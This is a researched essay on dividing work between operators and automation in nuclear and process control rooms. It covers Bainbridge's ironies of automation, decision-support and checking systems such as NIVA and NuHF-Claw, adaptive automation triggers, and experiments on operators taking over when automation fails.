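The NRC is still working out what to require. In its list of *Research Information Letters* (2026), it dates RIL 2026-02, *Autonomous Operations for Advanced Reactors*, to 1 May 2026. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, this document defines "autonomy" and "autonomous operations" and examines how greater autonomy affects the people involved and the need for review guidance. Its subtitle calls it a "topic characterization" and "needs assessment", so it is an early step towards guidance. A companion letter with recommendations on function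 allocation had no publication date when the NRC updated the list in August 2026.

### The operator who rarely acts

The main objection to this arrangement is that automation handles the easy conditions and leaves the hard ones to operators when they are least prepared, since they may have done very little for months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument famous in 1983. Morrow and Hughes Green accept much of it. They warn that situation awareness can suffer when people rarely intervene and then have to re-engage quickly, and that quiet periods can end in a surge of mental work. This already happens in today's plants, and they expect it to be more pronounced in advanced reactors.

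Learned controllers make the operator's job harder in another way. Theos and colleagues warn that models trained on historical or simulated data become unreliable when conditions fall outside that data. If a new feedstock makes the tank's reaction run faster than it ever did in the controller's training, the controller may keep choosing feed rates that look normal, and the operator has to realise that they are wrong before the protection system trips.

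Supporters reply that good displays, simulator training and adequate staffing can compensate. Morrow and Hughes Green recommend displays that show clearly what the automation is going to do, and regular practice in realistic simulators. They also want designers to identify the rare manual tasks that matter most and test whether crews can perform them in normal and abnormal scenarios. This testing would expose some weak designs before a plant opens, but experiments are needed to determine whether it prepares operators well enough for a real takeover.

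Each of these remedies has limits. A display can easily show that a finite state machine is in "heating" mode and waiting for 150 °C, but a learned controller may have no reason that simple to show. Before deployment, the engineers at Yokkaichi retrained the AI when its behaviour was hard to explain, but its valve movements still surprised the operators.

Simulator training keeps manual and diagnostic skills fresh, but it covers only events that someone anticipated. Supporters want people in the control room partly to handle the events that no one did. Extra staff would help during an emergency, but they would cost money that automation was supposed to save, and they would have even less to do the rest of the time.

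Supporters could argue that operators would get more practice by supervising a fleet of reactors. If a reactor needs help once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew handles a real event about once every five years. If the same crews oversee twenty such reactors, each handles about four events a year. However, they would know each reactor less well and could intervene on the wrong one.

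## The case for operators in control, with automation advising and checking them

On the third view, operators should choose the settings and take the important actions, while automation informs them, suggests explanations and checks for mistakes. An operator who has been running the plant all day doesn't have to work out what it is doing when an emergency starts. Ordinary control loops would still hold temperatures and flows at their targets, and the protection system would still trip the plant. Supporters object only to a program that makes the decisions between those two levels while a person looks on. In the stirred tank, the operator would choose the feed rate, and software would forecast the temperature and warn the operator if the rate looked too high.

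Some researchers expect the nuclear industry to insist on this arrangement. Zhao, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), says the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors.

### Bainbridge's argument

The main source of the reasoning behind this view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about process plants. She criticises designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers also make errors, and they still leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, which usually includes monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

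Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored for months may perform like a beginner. In the tank, such an operator might open the cooling valve too far, then close it too far when the temperature drops sharply. It would be hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's handling caused the swings. Something is also likely to be wrong with the process already when the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

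Operators also need knowledge to take over. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The retirements at Yokkaichi suggest that some plants are now run by operators who lack them.

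Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who controlled plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up predictions and plans, which are more useful than a list of readings. An operator who has to take over within a minute has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Monitoring may not keep that knowledge fresh if, as Bainbridge thought, people are bad at it. In experiments on vigilance, people miss more signals as time passes, though not all of them. Bainbridge overstated this when she cited such experiments to call it impossible to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Having operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem, since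 people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a computer that processes more variables than a person can, and does it faster. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask if they could stop the AI, for example, could see that the valve movements were unfamiliar but could not tell whether they were wrong.

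Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe in the tank's cooling system slowly clogs, the temperature loop opens the valve further to compensate. The temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open, then climbs. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to report unusual movements and to fail obviously, but the IAEA experts asked for automation that fails gradually. A designer can satisfy both by having the system announce a fault immediately but give up its functions one at a time.

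Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". She considered ways to improve supervision, such as a short period of manual control in every shift, and suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training because people so rarely intervene in them. She also proposed that people keep making the decisions with a computer's help, but acknowledged that this had problems too.

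Bainbridge based her argument on other people's experiments and a few anecdotes, one of them about a plant where the night shift switched to manual whenever managers were absent. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, looked back at her paper more than three decades later in a tribute, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. He judged that neither research nor experience had resolved the problems. He found about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by November 2016, which shows her influence but not whether she was right. An experiment he cites supports her better. Wickens and Kessel found that people who controlled a system manually were better at detecting its failures than people who monitored automation. Strauch also links a lack of manual practice to an accident, but in aviation rather than in a plant.

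### Decision support

Decision support diagnoses a problem or recommends a response and leaves the action to the operator. Suppose the tank is warming slowly. The software quickly compares many readings and detects that less cooling water is flowing than the valve position implies. It suggests a clogged pipe and recommends reducing the feed by 10%. The operator, however, may know something that the software does not, such as that a colleague has just closed a hand valve that has no sensor.

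In the 2010s, Idaho National Laboratory built a prototype of this kind, the computerized operator support system, which combined alarms, a diagnosis, recommended actions and electronic procedures. The diagnosis came from PRO-AID, an Argonne National Laboratory program that alerts staff to faults and explains them (*Nuclear power for AI, AI for nuclear power*, Communications of the ACM). PRO-AID relies on physical laws such as conservation of mass. If 10 kg of water enters a full pipe every second and only 8 kg comes out, either the pipe is leaking or a flow meter is wrong. An operator can check that reasoning in a few seconds, which is rarely possible with a learned model.

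Decision support can also be used entirely outside the control room. In August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for US nuclear plants. It developed NIVA with three industry bodies: the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the launch followed a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

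| Task | NIVA's role at launch |
|---|---|
| Answering plain-language questions from NRC guidance, industry standards and technical reports | Available |
| Finding relevant past events in operating records and answering questions about them | Available |
| Suggesting causes of equipment faults and steps for troubleshooting | In development |
| Making operating decisions or controlling equipment | Outside its role |

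The last row is based on an IEEE Spectrum article, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), that said NIVA reports to humans and does not "go anywhere near power plant operations". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, thinks regulation and risk will keep AI from making operating decisions in both the short and the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article. He told Axios, in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), that the purpose was to help workers do more, not to replace them.

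The troubleshooting assistant will bring NIVA closer to decisions about the plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it will suggest where equipment may have failed and cite records that engineers can check before they act. A citation lets an engineer confirm that a similar pump once failed because of a worn bearing, but not that this pump has the same fault. Diagnosis is also taking longer to deliver than search. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides from March, scheduled the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of the year, but in August the module was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

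### Checking automation

A checker leaves the first decision to the operator. When the operator selects an action on the screen, the checker briefly holds the command before it reaches the equipment. It compares the action with the current step of the procedure and can run a fast simulation to predict how the plant will respond. If it finds no problem, the command goes through. Otherwise, it shows a warning, requests confirmation or blocks the command. Researchers in South Korea have developed this idea for digital control rooms under the name "operation validation".

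The two comparisons catch different mistakes. Suppose the tank's procedure tells the operator to cut the feed and then open the cooling valve, but the operator opens the valve first. A check against the procedure would flag this even if the order made no difference, while a simulation would show the temperature falling safely, so the action would not be flagged. Except where the sequence matters, Bainbridge preferred to check the effects of actions, because this requires no assumption about how the operator means to reach the goal.

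Automation that checks an operator's action by forecasting its effects has to look far enough ahead. If the operator cools the tank too much, a ten-minute forecast would show a comfortably low temperature, and the automation would approve the action. It would detect the danger only with a longer forecast that also tracked the build-up of unreacted liquid, all of which might react at once when the tank warmed up again.

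Checking is most useful when a mistake takes a long time to show. Bainbridge observes that people controlling a process manually often see the results within seconds and correct their own errors, but they may get no such feedback when they set up automatic equipment. An operator who types 190 °C instead of 160 °C as the final target of a two-hour start-up will notice nothing wrong for most of that time, but an automated checker can flag the number immediately.

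### Limits and interlocks

Limits and interlocks let operators act freely within a safe range and stop them from leaving it. An interlock, like the one between the tank's stirrer and its feed valve, blocks a specific action under a specific condition. A limit caps a quantity, such as the feed rate, whatever the operator requests. Neither depends on inferring what the operator is trying to do.

German pressurised water reactors took this furthest with their limitation systems, which acted before a trip became necessary. If a main coolant pump stopped, the limitation system quickly reduced the reactor's power to a level the remaining pumps could handle, often avoiding a full shutdown. It could also block control rod withdrawal when the reactor was close to a limit. The crew then had a stable plant and time to investigate.

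Limitation systems act without the operator's approval, so they are a compromise for people who want operators in control. Those people can accept limits that are wide and rarely come into play. But if the limits allow only one feed rate at any moment, the operator no longer controls the feed rate. Limits also depend on sensors, and a broken sensor that shows a running stirrer as stopped will keep the feed valve shut unnecessarily. Designers therefore have to decide whether anyone may override the block.

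### How many warnings are true

An accurate checker can still be wrong most of the times that it speaks up. Suppose that operators take one wrong action in every 1,000, and that the checker flags 95% of the wrong actions and 2% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Correct actions | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

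The checker flags 2,093 actions, of which 95 are wrong. It gives about 21 false warnings for every true one because correct actions far outnumber mistakes. A crew that takes 200 actions per shift would see about four warnings each shift, and a true one roughly every five shifts.

A plain warning does little harm if it is false, but operators who have dismissed twenty in a row may not read the next one. Asking for confirmation forces operators to pause, though four ten-second pauses would take less than a minute of a shift. If operators correct themselves in 80% of the 95 cases where the checker is right, confirmation prevents 76 of the 100 mistakes, but it prevents only 19 if false warnings have taught them to click "yes" automatically and they correct themselves in just 20%.

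A block would prevent all 95 mistakes that the checker detects, 19 more than confirmation would prevent at its best. But the checker would also refuse 1,998 correct actions, or about 105 for each extra mistake prevented. Some refusals would merely annoy the crew, but one might stop an operator from opening a cooling valve in an emergency.

A general-purpose checker with this accuracy should therefore prompt the operator to confirm an action, not block it. Blocking suits the few actions that are almost never right, such as feeding the tank with the stirrer stopped, if the sensors are reliable and blocking the action leaves the plant in a safe state. A warning alone is enough for mistakes that the operator can easily reverse.

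Designers can raise the share of warnings that are true in two ways. They can reduce the false-alarm rate, but it would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before half of the warnings were true. Or they can check only the steps where people often go wrong, if they have a way to find those steps. Where one action in 50 is wrong, about half of the warnings will be true even with the original checker.

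### NuHF-Claw

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, April 2026) describes a research system from Tsinghua University in Beijing that tries to find those steps as the operator works. It is designed for digital control rooms, where operators reach valves and pumps through layers of screens and can lose their place or mistake one mode for another. The system estimates how hard the next steps will be for the operator and how likely a mistake is, then adjusts how much the software may do.

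A neural network first uses 33 plant measurements to identify what has gone wrong. A second program, which the same group presented earlier in *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses a map of the control-room screens to turn each line of the written procedure into a path of clicks. A line that looks simple can require many clicks, and one sequence in the NuHF-Claw study took 11.

The next program simulates an operator following that path. It uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of how people search a screen, recall information and move a mouse, to predict how long the steps will take. The designers assume that actual times spread around the predicted median in a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail of slow times, with a spread (σ) of 0.28. If an operator has a fixed time *t* available and the median is *m*, the chance of running out of time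 is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / 0.28),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a median of four minutes and six minutes available, the chance is about 7%. With eight minutes available, it falls to about 0.7%.

A language model separately estimates the chance of a mental error, such as misreading the situation, based on conditions like stress and task complexity. A "safety gate" combines the two estimates and compares the result with a threshold. When the risk is low, the software may help with minor navigation between screens. When the risk is high, the software can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and the operator must approve each action before the system carries it out.

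NuHF-Claw mostly predicts what a typical operator would experience on those screens and does not measure how the actual operator is coping. Eye tracking and brain recordings are planned for later. The gate also requires the operator's approval when it calculates that the operator is overloaded, which is when a person is least able to consider a suggestion carefully.

The simulator study provides limited evidence. Xiao and colleagues describe three graduate students who each spent 20 to 40 minutes shutting down a simulated gas-cooled reactor, but later refer to six participants. The roughly three hours of data they report fits six people better than three. The AutoGraph study used six graduate students, with the same session lengths and reward for speed, so the two studies may have used data from the same sessions.

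The NuHF-Claw team reports that the predicted times closely matched the recorded ones, and that the predicted workloads agreed with questionnaires participants filled in afterwards. The model gave the busiest of three operator roles a workload score of about 56, compared with 33 and 37 for the others. These results suggest that the simulated operator is a reasonable stand-in for a student working through a known procedure. The team did not compare people working with and without the system, did not test licensed operators, and reported no case in which the gate stopped a bad recommendation. It is therefore still unknown whether NuHF-Claw prevents mistakes.

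### Advice, blind spots and speed

Bainbridge herself raises the most awkward objection for supporters. An operator who follows advice responds more slowly and less fluently than one who works out the sequence unaided, and gets no practice in thinking. She adds that if the operator only carries out the computer's instructions, a machine could do that more reliably. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

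One remedy is to have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the software's, although this takes time. Automation that checks operators' decisions avoids more of the problem, because operators have to decide what to do before it responds. By Bainbridge's reasoning, it should preserve skill better than advice does, but operators could still become careless if they expected it to catch every mistake. Trials with operators are needed to test both possibilities.

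Advice can also gradually turn into control, as it did at Yokkaichi. AutoGraph can already click through a procedure with minimal operator input, although NuHF-Claw uses its output to support an operator. A plant that chooses decision support to keep its operators skilled would have to keep the approval step and forgo the savings from removing it.

Another objection is that a checker may repeat its designers' mistakes. The same engineers may write the procedure, build the simulator and program the checker. If they have misunderstood how the tank behaves when it is cold, the procedure will lead the operator into a mistake and the checker will approve it. In the earlier example, five of the 100 wrong actions got past the checker. If the shared misunderstanding made it miss 20 of them and it caught 95% of the other 80, 24 would get past.

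Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the checker separate sensors and having a different team build its model, but some overlap will remain because both teams learn from the same textbooks and operating history. The objection applies at least as strongly to automation that runs the plant alone. With a checker, both the operator and the software have to miss a mistake for it to go uncaught, and an operator who has worked with the real tank may know something the designers do not.

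People also respond too slowly to some failures. Bainbridge accepted that only reliable automation can respond to a failure that develops within seconds and without warning, and that nobody should build the plant if such automation is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses practised until they are automatic. Few supporters of operator control would want a person to replace the protection system, so the dispute is about events that take minutes or longer.

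Automated advice has to arrive in time for operators to use it. The language model in NuHF-Claw takes up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation, which is acceptable during a planned shutdown but not when a tank is about to reach its limit. The crew also needs time to read and consider the advice. That is easy on a quiet night but much harder just after a trip, when dozens of alarms are sounding.

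## The case for changing the division of work as conditions change

A division of work that suits a quiet night may not suit the minutes after a trip. Supporters of adaptive automation conclude that any fixed division will sometimes be wrong. They want automation to take on more work when the crew is busy and hand it back when the workload drops, so that operators stay involved and keep their skills.

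### Configurations, triggers and the interface

In *Adaptive Automation* (RIL-2020-05), a review for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe an adaptive system as having three parts. A configuration is a set of responsibilities for the crew and the automation. A trigger is a condition that makes the system switch configurations. The interface shows which configuration is in force, announces each switch, and lets operators request or refuse one.

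The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of tasks. If three tasks can each belong to either the operator or the automation, there are eight configurations and 56 possible switches between them, which is more than a crew could rehearse. Designers can instead offer two or three named configurations. O'Hara and Higgins describe one version, the "playbook", in which operators call up a prepared set of assignments as a sports team calls a play. Operators then don't have to assign each task separately, but a prepared play may not fit the situation exactly.

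### An upset in the stirred tank

Suppose the operator of the stirred tank also sends its product to a row of storage tanks and has to switch tanks whenever one fills. One night a cooling-water pump stops and the temperature starts to rise. The operator cuts the feed, sends a colleague to look at the pump and watches the temperature, while alarms arrive at more than one a minute. The current storage tank will be full in 20 minutes.

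The adaptive system counts the alarms and unfinished tasks and estimates that the operator is overloaded. It displays a message that automation will take over the storage tanks in 30 seconds because of the number of alarms, unless the operator objects. The operator doesn't object, and the screen confirms the change. Automation then switches tanks on time while the operator deals with the cooling.

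Forty minutes later the pump is running again and the alarms have stopped. The system offers the job back to the operator, showing which tank is filling and how full it is, and keeps doing the job until the operator accepts. This takeover is easy because the plant is calm and a slow response would do little harm.

Automation took the routine task here and left the diagnosis to the operator. An experiment by Kaber and colleagues (2005) supports that choice, although it used students and simulated air traffic control. Adaptive automation helped the students more when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the situation or made decisions.

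### Triggers and how they fail

| Trigger | Example in the tank | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator request | The operator presses a button to give up the storage tanks | A very busy operator doesn't get round to asking |
| Plant event | A pump failure starts the switch | The crew is overloaded by something that is not on the list of events |
| Measured performance | The operator has answered three alarms late | Help comes only after performance has dropped |
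| Physiological workload | Heart rate and brain activity cross a threshold | Talking, moving or strong emotion disturbs the signal |
| Modelled workload | A program estimates workload from alarms and open tasks | A novice and an expert get the same estimate |

Physiological triggers are attractive because they could bring help before the operator makes a mistake. Sebok and colleagues (2003) tested one on students doing a simple tracking task. One group got help when brain recordings showed their workload rising. A second group got help on the first group's schedule, regardless of workload, and a third got it at random. The first group tracked best and reported the lowest workload, so the timing of the help mattered as well as the amount. But a student doing a tracking task sits fairly still, and O'Hara and Higgins are unsure whether such measurements would work in a control room.

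Overload is also rare, so false alarms would outnumber true ones, as with checking automation. If an operator is overloaded 2% of the time, and the measure flags 90% of the overloaded minutes and 5% of the others, the operator is actually overloaded in only about one in four flagged minutes.

Designers can combine triggers so that one can work when another fails. In a study by Li and colleagues (2013), students moved a simulated robot arm with help that started when they requested it or when they performed poorly. They generally did better with both triggers than with either alone. Researchers who ran an experiment on operating a formaldehyde plant would go further and have automation take control when it predicts that the operator will fail.

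### Who starts the switch

Some authors call a system "adaptable" if only the operator can start a change in the division of work, and "adaptive" if the system can start one itself. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared the two in a study of students supervising several simulated vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they requested the changes themselves, but their workload was higher. Asking for help adds work when the operator has least time for it, though a single button would keep that extra work small.

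When the automation starts a switch, the operator doesn't have to do anything, but the change can come as a surprise. Li's students preferred to request changes themselves, partly because the automatic ones sometimes confused them. In the tank example, an operator who missed the message might change storage tanks just after the automation had done so, and send the product back to the full one. It is worse if the job returns to an operator who hasn't noticed, because then nobody is watching the storage tanks. The system in the example therefore waits for the operator to accept the job.

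Ordinary plant automation already surprises operators. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes research by Hurlen and colleagues on the automatic sequences that start and stop turbines at Nordic nuclear plants. The 19 participants, from five control rooms, reported unexpected behaviour when they switched from manual to automatic operation. They also found it hard to tell what they needed to do after an interruption. A system that also chose when to switch would give them one more thing to track.

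The interruption from switching can also cancel out the benefit of adaptive automation. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching harmed students' performance when their task load was high, which is when adaptive automation is supposed to help most.

### Adaptive systems in nuclear plants

O'Hara and Higgins found few adaptive systems in the nuclear industry, and describe them all as operator-commanded. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, the control system for normal operation lets operators work manually, follow its guidance or let it act. A plant event does trigger one switch. If the reactor or turbine trips, the system returns to manual, which gives the crew more work at a busy moment. This is defensible, because an automatic start-up program should not continue after a trip, but it is the reverse of what the tank's system does.

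The French utility EDF built a simulator prototype that let operators choose how much of each procedure to automate, but published no evaluation of it. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, had more modest plans when O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016. After a reactor tripped, automation would silence its alarms and rearrange the main display to suit the event. These changes would reduce the crew's workload without shifting authority over the plant, so the automation's mistakes would be easier to correct.

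The most relevant plant research comes from the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Halden, Norway. Bisio and Bloch (2023), in *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, had operators carry out a normal procedure with a prototype that ran most of the steps and could adjust to small deviations. They report high acceptance among the operators. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the operators liked the automation for long sequences but tended to take back control in critical ones. The operators also valued that it stopped when a disturbance interfered and showed them what it had detected.

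At first, most of these operators followed along on paper to check the prototype, then put the paper aside once the prototype had behaved as expected. In a second round, operators got to know the system as a group beforehand and didn't use the paper at all. Fernandes and colleagues read this as trust building faster. It could equally be the start of over-reliance, since the paper was an independent check, and it is impossible to tell which reading is right from a prototype that works well.

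This work has continued. Adaptive procedures are a theme of the *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs. Meeting programmes from IFE (2024) and IFE (2025) list the titles of talks on them for May 2025 and October 2026, but no results. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) and *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* report other recent nuclear experiments on how the level of automation affects workload and trust. These experiments do not test whether it helps to change the level as conditions change.

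### The NRC's two studies

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance and people's understanding of the automation, but that its effects on workload and situation awareness were mixed. They acknowledge that the research is limited, since most participants were students with little training and most tasks were simplified versions of flying drones or controlling air traffic. Several experiments also compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so automation of any kind might have produced the same gains.

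In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues (2009), students supervised simulated drones and ground vehicles with no automation, with automatic target recognition running all the time, or with recognition that came on only when their own detection of changes fell below a threshold. They noticed the most changes and reported the lowest workload with the adaptive version.

Ryser (2003) gives some support to the claim about understanding. Trainee operators ran a simulated methanol process, and those who practised at several levels of automation understood the automation's role better than those who trained mostly by hand or mostly with high automation. But the level changed between trials, not in response to anything the trainees or the plant did. A plant could get this benefit from scheduled periods of manual control, as NuScale planned, without any triggers.

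O'Hara and Higgins found only one direct test of whether adaptive automation helps people notice when the automation fails, and it comes from aviation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) asked non-professionals to supervise an automatic engine monitor in a flight simulation. Participants were about 66% better at supervising it after a period of doing the monitoring by hand.

O'Hara and Higgins also favour automation that follows the etiquette of a good crew, for instance by interrupting only with good reason, explaining what it is doing and being easy to overrule. Part of the support again comes from aviation, where Miller and Funk (2001) observed that helicopter crews spend about a third of their time talking about plans, intentions and who is doing what. They added a display to a cockpit assistant that showed its estimate of the crew's current task, which the crew could correct. Eight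 pilots tried it in a simulator and reported less workload, but did not think they had performed better.

In the second study, *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (RIL-2020-06), Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) are more cautious about etiquette and say it may be premature to recommend the approach without further research. They mainly wanted to find out whether the NRC's existing guidance was good enough for reviewing an adaptive system, and they went through it guideline by guideline.

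| Question for the reviewer | Existing guidance |
|---|---|
| Does the system warn operators of a switch, with time to override it? | Sufficient |
| Does it give the reason and confirm that the switch has happened? | Sufficient |
| How many configurations are too many? | None |
| How long should each one last? | Insufficient |
| Which trigger suits the application? | None |
| At what threshold should it act? | Insufficient |
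| What controls should operators have for overriding a machine-started switch? | None |

A reviewer can therefore require that operators have time to override a switch, but has no guideline for judging the control they use to override it. Higgins and colleagues suggest that, for now, reviewers adapt other criteria or rely on the applicant's own tests.

The NRC has since revised one of the two guidance documents, NUREG-0700. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) lists minor updates to five sections in Revision 4 and a new section on making the parts of an interface work together. Section 9, which covers automation and includes the guidelines on adaptive systems, is not listed, though the whole document was edited somewhat for readability. The gaps on configurations and triggers therefore appear to remain. *What Can the History of Function Allocation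 Tell Us About the Role*, which NRC staff published a few weeks before the revision, repeats that reviewers need more guidance on both.

### Switching back and forth

A system with a single threshold can repeatedly switch a task between automation and the operator. Suppose a workload score has a true value of 60, the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, and automation takes a task whenever a reading is above 60. Half of the readings fall on each side of the threshold, so with one independent reading a minute, the task would change hands about 30 times an hour.

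The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, or separate thresholds for switching on and off. If automation takes the task above 70 and returns it below 50, a reading has to stray by two standard deviations to cause a switch. The chance of that is about 2.3% per reading, so control switches once or twice an hour. A minimum dwell time keeps each configuration in force for a set period. If that period is 15 minutes, there can be no more than four switches an hour, however erratic the signal. Taylor and colleagues (2013) suggest a short delay before each switch to make sure the change in workload will last.

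All three remedies make the system slower to respond. A delay postpones help that the operator may need immediately, and a dwell time can hold the crew in the wrong configuration, so operators need a way to end it early. There is also little guidance on which values to choose. O'Hara and Higgins suggest borrowing methods used for "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly around their limits, but they found no research on how long a configuration should last.

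### Responsibility and validation

Warnings and confirmations help the operator who is looking at the screen. In a crew, one person may accept a switch in control while another, on the phone to a field operator, still believes the earlier arrangement applies. Requiring operators to start every switch doesn't solve this, because a colleague can miss a request as easily as an automatic change. Crews could announce each switch aloud, as they already do with procedure steps, but that adds talk to a busy control room.

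An adaptive design is also harder to prove safe. A validation test checks whether operators carry out their main tasks in a set of scenarios, and Higgins and colleagues point out that with an adaptive design those tasks depend on the configuration. If automation can take over at any step of a 20-step procedure and return control at any later step, the same scenario has 190 versions to consider.

Fernandes and colleagues see the same difficulty in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to make errors. Analysts could start with a version in which people do everything, then add variants for each transfer of control. They would still need to know whether an operator who has only watched the first fifteen steps performs the sixteenth as well as one who has done all fifteen.

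Supporters can avoid much of this by offering two or three configurations and letting only the operator switch between them. A test programme could cover those configurations, and the plant would not have to measure the operator's state. But plants have let operators choose between manual and automatic control for decades, and O'Hara and Higgins do not count that as adaptive automation. The restricted version also does not help an operator who is too overloaded to switch configurations.

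## Does more automation weaken an operator's ability to take over?

To take over safely, an operator has to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge argued that capable automation erodes that knowledge, while supporters of human supervision think good displays and regular practice can preserve it. Experiments can test part of this disagreement by giving some people more automation than others, introducing a failure, and comparing how well they cope. Researchers have run such experiments for more than thirty years, mostly with students, and still dispute whether the results apply to plant operators.

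### The lumberjack hypothesis

The best-known prediction is that more automation should improve performance and reduce the operator's workload while it works, but that when it fails, the operators who had the most automation should perform worst because they have followed the process least closely. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model of automation, and his colleagues named this prediction after a lumberjack's trees, which fall harder the taller they are.

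Suppose three operators each run a stirred tank. The first sets the feed rate by hand, the second approves changes that a program recommends, and the third watches a program make the changes. Normally, the third tank stays closest to its target. If the programs crash while the temperature is rising, the first operator carries on as before, and the second at least remembers the last few changes. The third should recover most slowly, because that operator first has to find out what the feed rate is and which way the program was moving it.

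The hypothesis is that every increase in automation weakens an operator's ability to take over, which is a stronger claim than that people need practice. Testing it requires a way to tell which of two designs is more automated. Wickens and his colleagues count a design as more automated if the machine does more within one of the four stages or takes on a later stage as well. Some pairs of designs have no clear order, such as a program that makes a complete diagnosis but never acts and one that helps a little at every stage.

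### Eighteen experiments, mostly with students

The main support for the hypothesis is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.

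| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation clearly helps in routine work, but it is less certain that it harms performance after a breakdown. Nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown. It was worse with more automation in five, practically unrelated to automation in three and better with more automation in one. The team tested each average only in the direction they had predicted, which is legitimate, but a test that allowed for either direction would give p-values of about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

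Rankings also leave out the size of an effect. A takeover that is two seconds slower counts the same as one that is two minutes slower if both differences are statistically significant, yet only the two-minute delay would matter to an operator with five minutes to cool the tank.

The most useful result for designers comes from six experiments that compared designs in which software only analyses the situation with designs in which it also chooses the action. The average tau after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeovers are a serious concern. They also doubted the common advice that a moderate degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

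The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One tested air traffic controllers, one tested airline pilots, and two tested military personnel who were at best partly expert in the task. Three of these four experiments measured awareness, and none of the three found that it fell with more automation.

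### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Skraaning, of IFE in Halden, then tested the hypothesis with data from a 2002 nuclear simulator experiment originally run for other purposes. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant. A computerised procedure system helped them test the reactor's pressure relief system. Each crew worked under four conditions. In one, the crew carried out the procedure manually, and in the other three the computerised system did progressively more of it.

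The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which operate the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve open. The procedure system could not continue because the next step depended on the relief valve being shut. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve. Later in the session, a new disturbance and then an automatic reactor trip required the relief system again, so the stuck valve continued to cause problems.

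Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that the crews handled the failure no worse with more automation and that their workload did not change reliably. Their awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.
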